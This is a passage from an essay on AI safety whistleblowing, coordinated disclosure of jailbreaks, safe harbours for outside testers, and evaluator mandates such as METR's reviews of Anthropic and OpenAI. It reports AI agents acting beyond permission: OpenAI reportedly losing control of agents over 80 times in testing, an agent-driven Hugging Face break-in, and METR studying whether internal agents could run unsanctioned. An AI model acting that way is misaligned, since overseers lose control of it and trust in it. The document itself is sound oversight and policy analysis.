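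The **public interest** in *Guja* concerned political interference with prosecutors, and in *Heinisch* it concerned the care of patients who often couldn't complain for themselves. In *Halet* the court sorted the matters an employee may reveal into three kinds, in decreasing order of weight: unlawful conduct, lawful but reprehensible conduct, and information that feeds a public controversy about whether something harms the public interest. It also rejected the Luxembourg judges' view that Halet's documents had to contain something essential and new. The public was already debating tax avoidance, and the tax returns of well-known companies helped ordinary readers follow the debate.

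Four of the dissenting judges objected to the controversy category. They wrote that almost anything can start a debate, including a politician's health or bank balance, and that professional secrecy would mean little if a debate were enough to override it. *New Wine in Old Bottles* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) criticized the court from the other side, arguing that it still fell short and that the 2008 test didn't meet whistleblowers' particular needs.

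Under the detriment criterion, the judges originally weighed only the harm to the employer, such as the loss of public confidence in the prosecutors in *Guja* and the damage to a company's reputation in *Heinisch*. *Halet* widened the criterion to all the harm that a disclosure does, including harm to clients, to professional secrecy and to the public interest in preventing theft. Halet's employer, PwC, had a difficult year after the leak, but its turnover then grew. Halet had taken the documents unlawfully, which counted against him, but the court still decided that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed all the harm.

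**Sanction.** Finally, the court asks how severely the person was punished and whether the punishment would frighten others into silence. Dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in labour law. Halet's fine was small, but the judges thought the conviction itself mattered, especially as he had already lost his job. After the judgment in Guja's favour, the Prosecutor General's Office dismissed him a second time, and he won again in 2018.

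The severity of the sanction has no bearing on whether the person was entitled to speak, because the sanction comes afterwards. That leaves five criteria for judging legitimacy. Someone who wins at the European Court of Human Rights may have won partly because the punishment was excessive.

The court applies these criteria only to people who owe a duty of loyalty. When several Bosnian organisations made accusations about a radio station's employee, the judges didn't ask whether the organisations had tried other channels, because they owed the station no loyalty, but did expect them to verify their facts. An independent AI researcher is in much the same position and doesn't have to try other channels first, though Bok's demands for accuracy and fairness still apply. A contracted evaluator is harder to classify. The court considers the actual working relationship rather than job titles, so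 an evaluator who works beside a developer's staff and depends on the developer for income might well count as an insider.

### Article 15 and its time limits

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) makes the last-resort view more precise, although it covers only breaches of EU law. Article 15 protects a person who goes public in either of two situations.

In the first, she has already reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The recipient has seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to follow it up. An authority can take up to six months in justified cases, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. So an employee who goes directly to an authority may have to wait a little over three months before going public, or six in a justified case. If she reports to the company first, and both it and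 the authority take the full time allowed, she could wait more than nine months.

In the second situation, she doesn't have to report first. This applies if she reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. It also applies if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would be unlikely to lead to effective action, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. The Parliament's summary joins these conditions with "and", as if she needed both a failed report and an emergency, but the enacted text uses "or".

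The exception for retaliation covers only retaliation that would follow a report to the authority. An employee who fears only her manager can still report to the authority, so that fear doesn't entitle her to go to the press.

The Strasbourg court prefers employees to report inside the company first, while the directive lets them choose between the company and the authority. Neither lets an employee go straight to the press merely because that would be quicker or attract more attention.

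### The employee and the forty sessions

The employee in the hypothetical case has a promising claim under the six criteria, but the answer depends on facts that the case doesn't include.

| Criterion | What the case gives | What would decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channels | Nothing about whether she has told anyone | Whether she has complained, who would handle a complaint, and whether that person approved the release |
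| Authenticity | She ran the tests and knows the count | Whether another team ran more sessions that she didn't see |
| Good faith | No sign of a grudge or payment | Whether she is in a dispute with the company or about to join a rival |
| Public interest | A broken promise about biological weapons, and a misleading sentence covering it | Whether the law required the company to keep the promise |
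| Detriment | The number 40 gives away no method | Whether she also hands over logs that contain the test questions |
| Sanction | None so far | What the company does to her afterwards |

Suppose she reported the shortfall, and the executive who had approved the release closed the complaint without explanation. She asked colleagues whether anyone had run further sessions, and nobody had. She then reported to an authority, heard nothing, and gave a journalist only the number and the sentence in the model report. She now meets every criterion that concerns her own conduct.

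Suppose instead that she saw the count on a dashboard and sent a journalist the complete logs that evening, without first using the reporting channels. A single question would have told her that another team had run sixty more sessions under a different project name. The logs also contained material that could help someone get around the model's safeguards. She may have meant well, but she would probably lose her case.

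Most real cases would fall between these two. Suppose she complained once, got a vague reply and went to the press two weeks later. The result would depend on whether another complaint could have worked, and the court's past rulings would help her on this point. In both *Guja* and *Heinisch*, the judges accepted the employee's claim that other channels would have been useless because nobody gave them enough evidence to the contrary. To win this point, a developer would need to show that complaints made through its channel change decisions.

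Because the court doesn't rank its criteria, she can't work out beforehand how it would rule. A grave danger might excuse a hasty disclosure, but she would have to guess how grave a judge would find it. She can still reduce the uncertainty with little effort by asking one more colleague, putting her complaint in writing and leaving the logs where they are.

### The cost of waiting

Opponents of the last-resort view say it is too slow for AI. If the employee discovers the shortfall two weeks before a release and gives an authority its full three months, the model will have been public for about eleven weeks before she may speak. By then the company may be preparing its successor, and her information will interest fewer people.

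The exception for irreversible damage answers part of this objection, and how much depends on the kind of release. If the company is about to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, it can never take them back, so an employee with good evidence of a serious danger has a strong reason not to wait. If customers can reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can withdraw it or add safeguards later, though it can't undo harm that has already happened. In either case, forty clean sessions are weak grounds for claiming an emergency. She would need something more, such as a session in which the model gave dangerous help.

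The employee can also shorten the wait by complaining to the company and to an authority on the same day, and telling both when the model is due for release. Heinisch's lawyer warned Vivantes on 9 November 2004 and filed the criminal complaint four weeks later, on 7 December, although the nurse had been complaining for much longer.

A senior researcher at a private chemical factory in Armenia warned his managers three times in February and March 2010 that the factory was handling chemical waste dangerously, according to the legal research site Lexploria. On 22 April, eleven weeks after his first warning, he gave an interview to a newspaper. The factory dismissed him, and his contract forbade him to publish trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found in *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) that his freedom of expression had been violated, though it didn't decide whether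 he was a whistleblower.

The objection is a good reason to reject a rigid rule that every authority must first get all the time the law allows it. It is a weaker argument against the underlying principle that people should go public only when no milder route has a realistic chance of working before the harm happens. When a company releases models every few months, the directive's time limits are a poor guide to whether a milder route could work in time. But emailing the head of safety takes about an hour, so urgency alone doesn't justify skipping it.

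### Gaps that break no rule

Some safety gaps aren't unlawful, such as a broken framework commitment at a company that California's law doesn't cover. If the gap breaks no EU rule either, the directive gives no protection, because there is no breach to report. Authorities may also have no power to act, in which case reporting the gap to them won't fix it.

*Halet* seems to solve this problem by letting employees go directly to the media when the trouble lies in their employer's lawful, normal business. Oddly, this means employees who discover unlawful conduct usually have to try other channels first, while those who discover something lawful may be able to skip them, even though unlawful conduct carries the most weight as a matter of public interest. The rules differ because managers have some motive to stop a crime but little motive to abandon their business.

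That reasoning fits PwC better than it fits most AI developers. Halet would have had to ask his firm to give up a profitable service. The employee with the forty sessions would only be asking the company to correct one sentence or explain why forty sessions were enough. The company could agree within a day and go on selling its model. She should therefore ask, even if nothing unlawful has happened, and she would learn a good deal from a refusal. The reasoning in *Halet* fits better when the gap is company policy, for example if executives had decided to advertise a hundred sessions for every model and always run forty. Asking them to stop would then probably achieve little.

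De George's conditions are less helpful here because they require serious harm, which a misleading sentence about a model that is probably safe may never cause. The court's category of lawful but reprehensible conduct is a better guide, because it lets an employee treat the deception as wrong in itself while giving it less weight than a crime.

### Documents she may not take

The demand for evidence can leave an insider with no good option. If she makes a claim without documents, the company can deny it and people may dismiss her as disgruntled, but copying the test logs to prove it may break the law as well as her contract. Halet won although he had taken documents unlawfully, but the court counted this against him, and a whistleblower whose disclosure was of less public interest could lose.

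De George's answer partly depends on the difference between being permitted to speak out and having a duty to. He requires documents only for the duty, so an employee without them may still be permitted to speak out. But this doesn't help her convince anyone.

The evidence she needs depends on whom she tells. A board member can look up the session count, and an authority may have the power to demand the records, so she only needs to tell them the count, the dates and where the company keeps the logs. A journalist usually can't check any of this without a leaked document or a second source. She can often make her case to the board or an authority without taking any documents, which is a practical reason, apart from loyalty, to try them first.

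If those routes fail, she can still go public with a claim that would be easy to disprove if it were false. She could say, "The report says you followed your framework, and I ran the tests and counted forty sessions." If the company had run a hundred, it could publish the count without revealing any test questions. Silence wouldn't prove her right, since the company might have legal reasons to say nothing, but a regulator or reporter would have a specific question to pursue.

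## The case for giving the developer notice before publishing

The main argument for giving the developer notice is that it protects the public. If an independent researcher publishes a way to get dangerous help from a model, anyone can copy the method until the developer blocks it. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the developer first and publishes after a fixed time. The developer benefits only incidentally. She has promised it nothing, so the duties of loyalty that restrain an employee don't apply to her. Contracted evaluators settle the matter in their agreements, so the question mostly concerns people without one.

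### How coordinated disclosure works

One of the main organisers of coordinated disclosure for ordinary software is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of flaws since 1988. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, it boils the process down to asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. In practice, a case usually goes like this:

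1. The researcher reports the flaw to the company that makes the software, or asks CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and investigates. If it doesn't reply, some researchers warn it and then publish, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.
3. The deadline starts to run. CERT/CC aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker.
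4. The maker releases a fix, known as a patch, and users install it.
5. The researcher or CERT/CC publishes the details.

CERT/CC has used the 45-day deadline since October 2000, and it applies whether or not a patch exists. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It tells the maker its plans before publishing and includes the maker's statement, even one that disputes the finding. CERT/CC says it doesn't set a shorter deadline because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

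Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 the team announced a trial in which it also reveals, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that the flaw exists (Willis, 2025). These early notices name the maker, the product and the deadline but give no technical details. They are meant to help companies that build other firms' components into their own products and are often slow to pass on fixes. The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws that the team had reported to Apple four days earlier, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

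### The dispute over deadlines

Disclosure was already a long-running dispute when CERT/CC introduced its 45-day deadline. Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish everything immediately. They argue that criminals may already know about a flaw, and that users can't protect themselves from flaws they haven't been told about. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", and that they don't need that long.

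Some people want researchers to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, or permanently, because publishing it would reveal it to attackers who could never have found it themselves. But secrecy works only if nobody else finds the flaw, and it gives the developer little reason to fix it quickly.

CERT/CC disagrees with both sides. It sees no public benefit in announcing a flaw at once if nobody appears to be exploiting it. But in its experience, researchers who have no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public anyway to make the company act. So part of the case for a deadline is that researchers will keep to it.

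A developer that delays a fix saves engineering time, while its users bear most of the harm from any attacks in the meantime. Without a deadline, it will tend to work more slowly than its users would like. A publication date gives it a reason to hurry, because attacks will increase after publication and customers will know whom to blame. But publishing before the patch is ready leaves users worse off until it arrives.

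As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose a developer can fix a flaw in 40 days if it hurries, but takes 150 if nobody presses it. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it harm one user a day. Once the details are public, attackers harm 20 users a day until the patch arrives.

| Researcher's policy | Maker's response | Users harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never publish | Fixes the flaw on day 150 | 150 |
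| Publish at once | Hurries, fixes it on day 40 | 800 |
| Publish after 15 days | Hurries, fixes it on day 40 | 515 |
| Publish after 45 days | Hurries, fixes it on day 40 | 40 |
| Publish after 45 days | Does nothing until publication, then hurries, fixes it on day 85 | 845 |

The 45-day deadline gives both the best and the worst results in the table. With these numbers, it does better than silence only if the maker takes the deadline seriously more than about 86% of the time. If attackers were already harming 20 users a day before publication, secrecy would protect nobody, which is why CERT/CC publishes sooner when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

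### Whether publication speeds up fixes

The argument for deadlines therefore depends on how makers respond to publicity. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that also catalogued flaws, and estimated that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

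For example, a company with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would patch the flaw within 45 days about 36% of the time. With a 2.5% chance each day, it would do so about 68% of the time.

Makers also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private. Makers were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, so a respected coordinator may matter as well as publicity. But the published flaws weren't chosen at random. Researchers may have been quicker to publish flaws that were easy to fix, or CERT/CC may have picked cases that makers would have taken seriously anyway. The result is good evidence that publicity makes software companies fix flaws faster, but weaker evidence for the 45-day deadline in particular, which works mostly through the threat of publicity.

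### What carries over to AI

AI developers have the same motive to delay as software companies, but many flaws in their models cannot be cleanly patched. A software flaw is usually a mistake that a programmer can find and correct. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, exploits something the model learned from an enormous amount of training data. If the developer blocks the wording that a researcher reports, someone else can reword the request and get through. The researcher and the developer may never agree on whether the problem is fixed. A researcher who promises to wait for a fix could therefore wait forever, so a deadline like CERT/CC's, which runs out whether or not a fix exists, suits AI better.

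A jailbreak may work on several developers' models. If a researcher tells only the company whose model she tested, she leaves the other companies' users exposed when she publishes. CERT/CC deals with the same problem in software by telling every maker who might help, often including some whose products turn out to be safe. An AI researcher would need to do the same, or find a coordinator who could. Notice does less good if a developer has published a model's weights, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using the unrepaired copy.

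Flaws also differ in whether people can act on a warning about them. If you learn that your web browser has a flaw, you can stop using it until it is patched, but if you learn that a model will help a stranger make a biological weapon, avoiding the model won't protect you. The best argument for full disclosure, that people can protect themselves, mostly fails in such cases. CERT/CC's policy is to publish especially serious threats sooner, but the seriousness of a flaw like this is a reason to withhold the method for longer, possibly forever. The argument for full disclosure is much stronger when the model's own users are at risk, for example because a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, since they can stop asking it.

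A researcher can often disclose that a method works without disclosing the method itself. Suppose a developer says that its filter reliably blocks requests for help with a dangerous technique, and a researcher gets past it in seven out of ten attempts. The developer needs time to deal with the method, but she can show that the filter falls short of the claim by publishing her success rate without her prompts. Project Zero's early notices similarly disclose that a vulnerability has been found without explaining how to exploit it.

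Publishing the figures might encourage others to look for a way through the filter. Willis doesn't think this is a serious danger in software, where everybody already expects complex systems to have flaws, and people probably expect jailbreaks by now too. So a good reason to keep the method private for 90 days doesn't justify leaving a false claim about the filter uncorrected for that long.

### Whether testers can safely give notice

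It is hard to insist that researchers report flaws to a developer that may punish them for it. A person who reports a jailbreak usually admits to breaking the company's terms of service, which generally forbid users to get around safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. These terms let the companies take legal action or close a researcher's account, often with no explanation or appeal.

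Longpre and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts in the course of public-interest research. They give details of only one case, to protect the people involved. An artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work had his account suspended repeatedly and lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws that companies could use to sue testers, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against getting around technical protections on copyrighted material. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

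Longpre and colleagues also report that fear leads some researchers to share findings only with close contacts, publish late, or choose safer subjects. This evidence comes from their informal conversations with each other and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred. Many of them do this kind of testing, so they also had a personal interest in the outcome. The terms of service are public, however, so readers can check them without relying on these conversations.

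They propose that developers make two promises, in exchange for which researchers would follow ordinary disclosure rules.

- **A legal safe harbour.** The developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith. The researcher promises to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or exposing their data.
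- **A technical safe harbour.** The developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal to those it suspends.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, and not on who they claim to be. Someone who published a dangerous method without notice, or used it to cause harm, would lose the protection. This answer works better for the legal promise than for the technical one, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving, and it often can't tell a careful tester from someone who really wants the answer. Advance approval by a university would help, but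 it would leave out the outsiders the proposal is mainly meant to protect.

Companies had made only some of these promises by March 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had legal safe harbours, but these mostly covered ordinary security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object most to this condition, since the company would be judging its own critic. They found that OpenAI had gone furthest. After seeing a draft of their proposal, it extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though they still found the scope unclear.

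Policymakers have since taken up the idea. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators to California. But in August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch wrote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no company offers independent testers real protection, and that the whistleblower bills before Congress leave out unpaid testers. Koch runs the campaign group AIWI, and others could argue that policies like OpenAI's do offer real protection.

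If a developer promises not to retaliate and has somewhere to send reports, it can reasonably expect to hear about a jailbreak first. If it threatens testers, the researcher still shouldn't publish the method straight away, because the public needs protection from it, but she doesn't have to reveal who she is. She could ask a coordinator to pass on the report, as CERT/CC does for software, withholding the reporter's name on request. She could also publish the fact that the safeguard fails without describing the method.

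### Gaps in public documents

Some researchers find safety gaps without testing a model, by comparing what a developer promised in one document with what it reported in another. The case for advance notice is much weaker here, because both documents are already public, so publishing the comparison reveals nothing confidential and gives attackers no new information.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made an accusation of this kind against OpenAI, which had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was, for the first time, treating a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's safety framework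 requires models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which makes the framework binding.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying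 on indirect ones.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the rule's wording ambiguous.

The Midas Project showed that a reasonable reader could think the framework required safeguards that OpenAI hadn't applied, and that OpenAI had explained its own reading only when it released the model. It did not prove that OpenAI had broken the law. Private notice would probably have added little, because OpenAI's main defence was already in the safety report. Ninety days' notice would have kept the question from the public until May.

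In September the Midas Project made a complaint that was easier to check, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, set out risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control over its systems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three for every danger. It then released three major models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied and that its older framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. Anyone can look for the tiers in the model reports, and OpenAI's reply, as Forlini reports it, doesn't explain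 why they are missing.

Notice might have helped more this time. OpenAI may have worked out the tiers but not published them, and if so, it could have corrected the omission within days. But it could also have done so quietly, and the public would never have learned that three models had come out without published tiers. A researcher should save dated copies of the documents before giving notice of a gap like this.

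No regulator or court had publicly ruled on either allegation by mid-November. In February the state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair business practices, including misleading statements about the safety of its testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on those claims. Reports of the suit don't mention the Midas Project's complaints, so the suit is not an official answer to them.

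California's suit against OpenAI shows how little outsiders can learn from documents alone. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Comparing documents can reveal contradictions between them, but it can't reveal an incident that the developer left out of all of them.

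Even when publishing a method would put nobody at risk, a researcher has a reason to contact the developer first, because she may be wrong. Fairness to the people she accuses, which Bok asks of whistleblowers, is another reason. Journalists routinely ask companies for comment before publishing, and this need not take more than a few days.

In the constructed case, the independent researcher inferred from published dates that the developer couldn't have run 100 test sessions before release. He could be wrong if several teams ran sessions at the same time, or if testing began before the date he assumed. He could send the company his calculation, ask how many sessions it ran, and say that he will publish in a week. If the company answers "a hundred" and explains the dates, he has avoided a false accusation. If it says forty, or doesn't reply, he can publish his calculation along with any reply.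 He has no reason to agree to a longer wait, because a week is enough time for the company to count its own sessions.

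## The case for publishing under an agreed mandate

A contracted evaluator has promised to keep the developer's secrets, but the developer may also have agreed to let it publish its findings. If so, publishing them breaks no confidence, and nobody has to decide first whether the danger is grave enough or whether the company has had long enough to respond. Supporters of this arrangement compare it with the older professions of financial auditing and bank examination, in which reporting bad news is part of the job and doesn't require becoming a whistleblower. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion that shareholders can read. Bank examiners, some of whom work permanently inside the largest American banks, report to the regulator that employs them.

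### Why the terms should come first

Sagar's objection that nobody authorised leakers to judge has little force against an evaluator the developer invited to do so. An evaluator can also ask for missing records, interview the staff who made a decision and show the company a draft, so it is less likely than a lone employee to misread a situation.

The two sides also need to agree before either knows what the evaluator will find. A developer that decides after reading the report will tend to block unfavorable findings. Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 assessments, 20 of which find a serious safety gap, and that developers can veto publication. The developers block 15 of the 20 reports that describe a serious gap and, for ordinary commercial reasons, 8 of the other 80. The public sees 77 reports, 5 of which describe a serious gap, and would conclude that about 6% of assessments find one,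 when the true figure is 20%.

If the public knew that 23 assessments had produced no report, it could guess that something was wrong with many of them, and in this example it would be right in 15 cases. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe is meant to give the public at least that information. If a developer can block a report silently, the public can't tell the blocked assessment from one that never started.

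Whether an evaluator has a real mandate depends on details that a press release may leave out, such as whether the developer can stop publication, remove passages, choose what the evaluator examines, or withdraw halfway without anyone noticing.

### How METR's terms changed

These details can vary widely, as they have in METR's agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing, but no formal arrangement committed them to do so again.

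Some later agreements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval, which amounted to a veto. METR also left material out of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Sato, a METR staff member, the published report omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of these omissions had affected the conclusions.

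METR also began reviewing developers' own risk assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. METR said afterwards that its practices would not have been adequate against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, Anthropic again gave METR (2026) non-public evidence, for a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

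In a review like this, the developer largely sets the scope, because it writes the claim the evaluator checks. The evaluator can still reject the claim, as METR (2026) did in May, when it decided that one section of another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But the evaluator may never get to a question the developer chose not to raise.

The pilot Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 changed both the scope of the evaluation and what the companies could veto. METR chose to examine whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and much private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public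 facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

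The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It stated at the top of the report that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but it acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note in the text.

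METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities, and sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

That last admission may be less serious than it sounds, because a careful author should usually drop a claim that is both shaky and beside the point. It would be a problem if METR had kept flattering claims that were just as shaky, and readers can't check this because they never saw the ones it dropped. Avoiding comparisons was probably worse for the public. It is reasonable to ask which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, and METR deliberately made that hard to answer.

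In August METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI, shortly after publishing its own outline of what outside investigators should ask about such an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. That scope appears to exclude whether executives had ignored employees' warnings about monitoring.

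The aftermath is a good argument for settling terms in writing. Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over how he had communicated with METR. Whether or not his account is accurate, clear written terms protect the developer's staff as well as the evaluator, because they show what employees may tell the evaluator.

On 20 October METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi headed his account of the review by saying that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk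 was low.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR told readers this without publishing the examples. That is much more useful than saying only that some material is missing, which doesn't tell readers whether to be more worried or less.

### A factor of two

METR's reviews of 5 November contain the clearest example so far of an evaluator using its mandate to expose a safety gap. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, so it matters a good deal whether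 the speed-up is already twofold.

In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

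The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2. But it sounded like a firm denial of something the company privately thought might well be true. Suppose the uncertainty was about as wide as the range METR later gave for a related figure, with a one in ten chance that the speed-up was below 1.3 and a one in ten chance that it was above 3. If the middle estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 is about 48%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the middle estimate should be 1.8, the chance is still about 37%.

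The sentence is therefore a mild overstatement. Anthropic disclosed that the speed-up was significant, and it showed METR the private wording, which a company trying to hide the discrepancy would be unlikely to do. Still, no outsider could have found the gap by comparing published documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, because the more doubtful wording wasn't public. Without METR, the public would have learned of the gap only if an employee had broken confidence.

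METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, working with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa, other assumptions about task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

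The public benefited from METR's access to internal records. From released models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. With unreleased models included, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's finding doesn't prove that Anthropic's August sentence was false, because it describes October and measures how fast the models improved for any reason, while the sentence was about AI's contribution. METR's subjective guess was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, so whether Anthropic had met its own threshold depends partly on how one reads the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it had. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold,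 but it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR had seen, an analysis of what might slow further progress, and, as Rodriguez notes, most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

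thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data, which covered matters such as scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training, computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information at all. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

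METR sets out its own rights in a statement reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. It could freely publish its high-level conclusions about risk, and say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used these rights to include a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected, and that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

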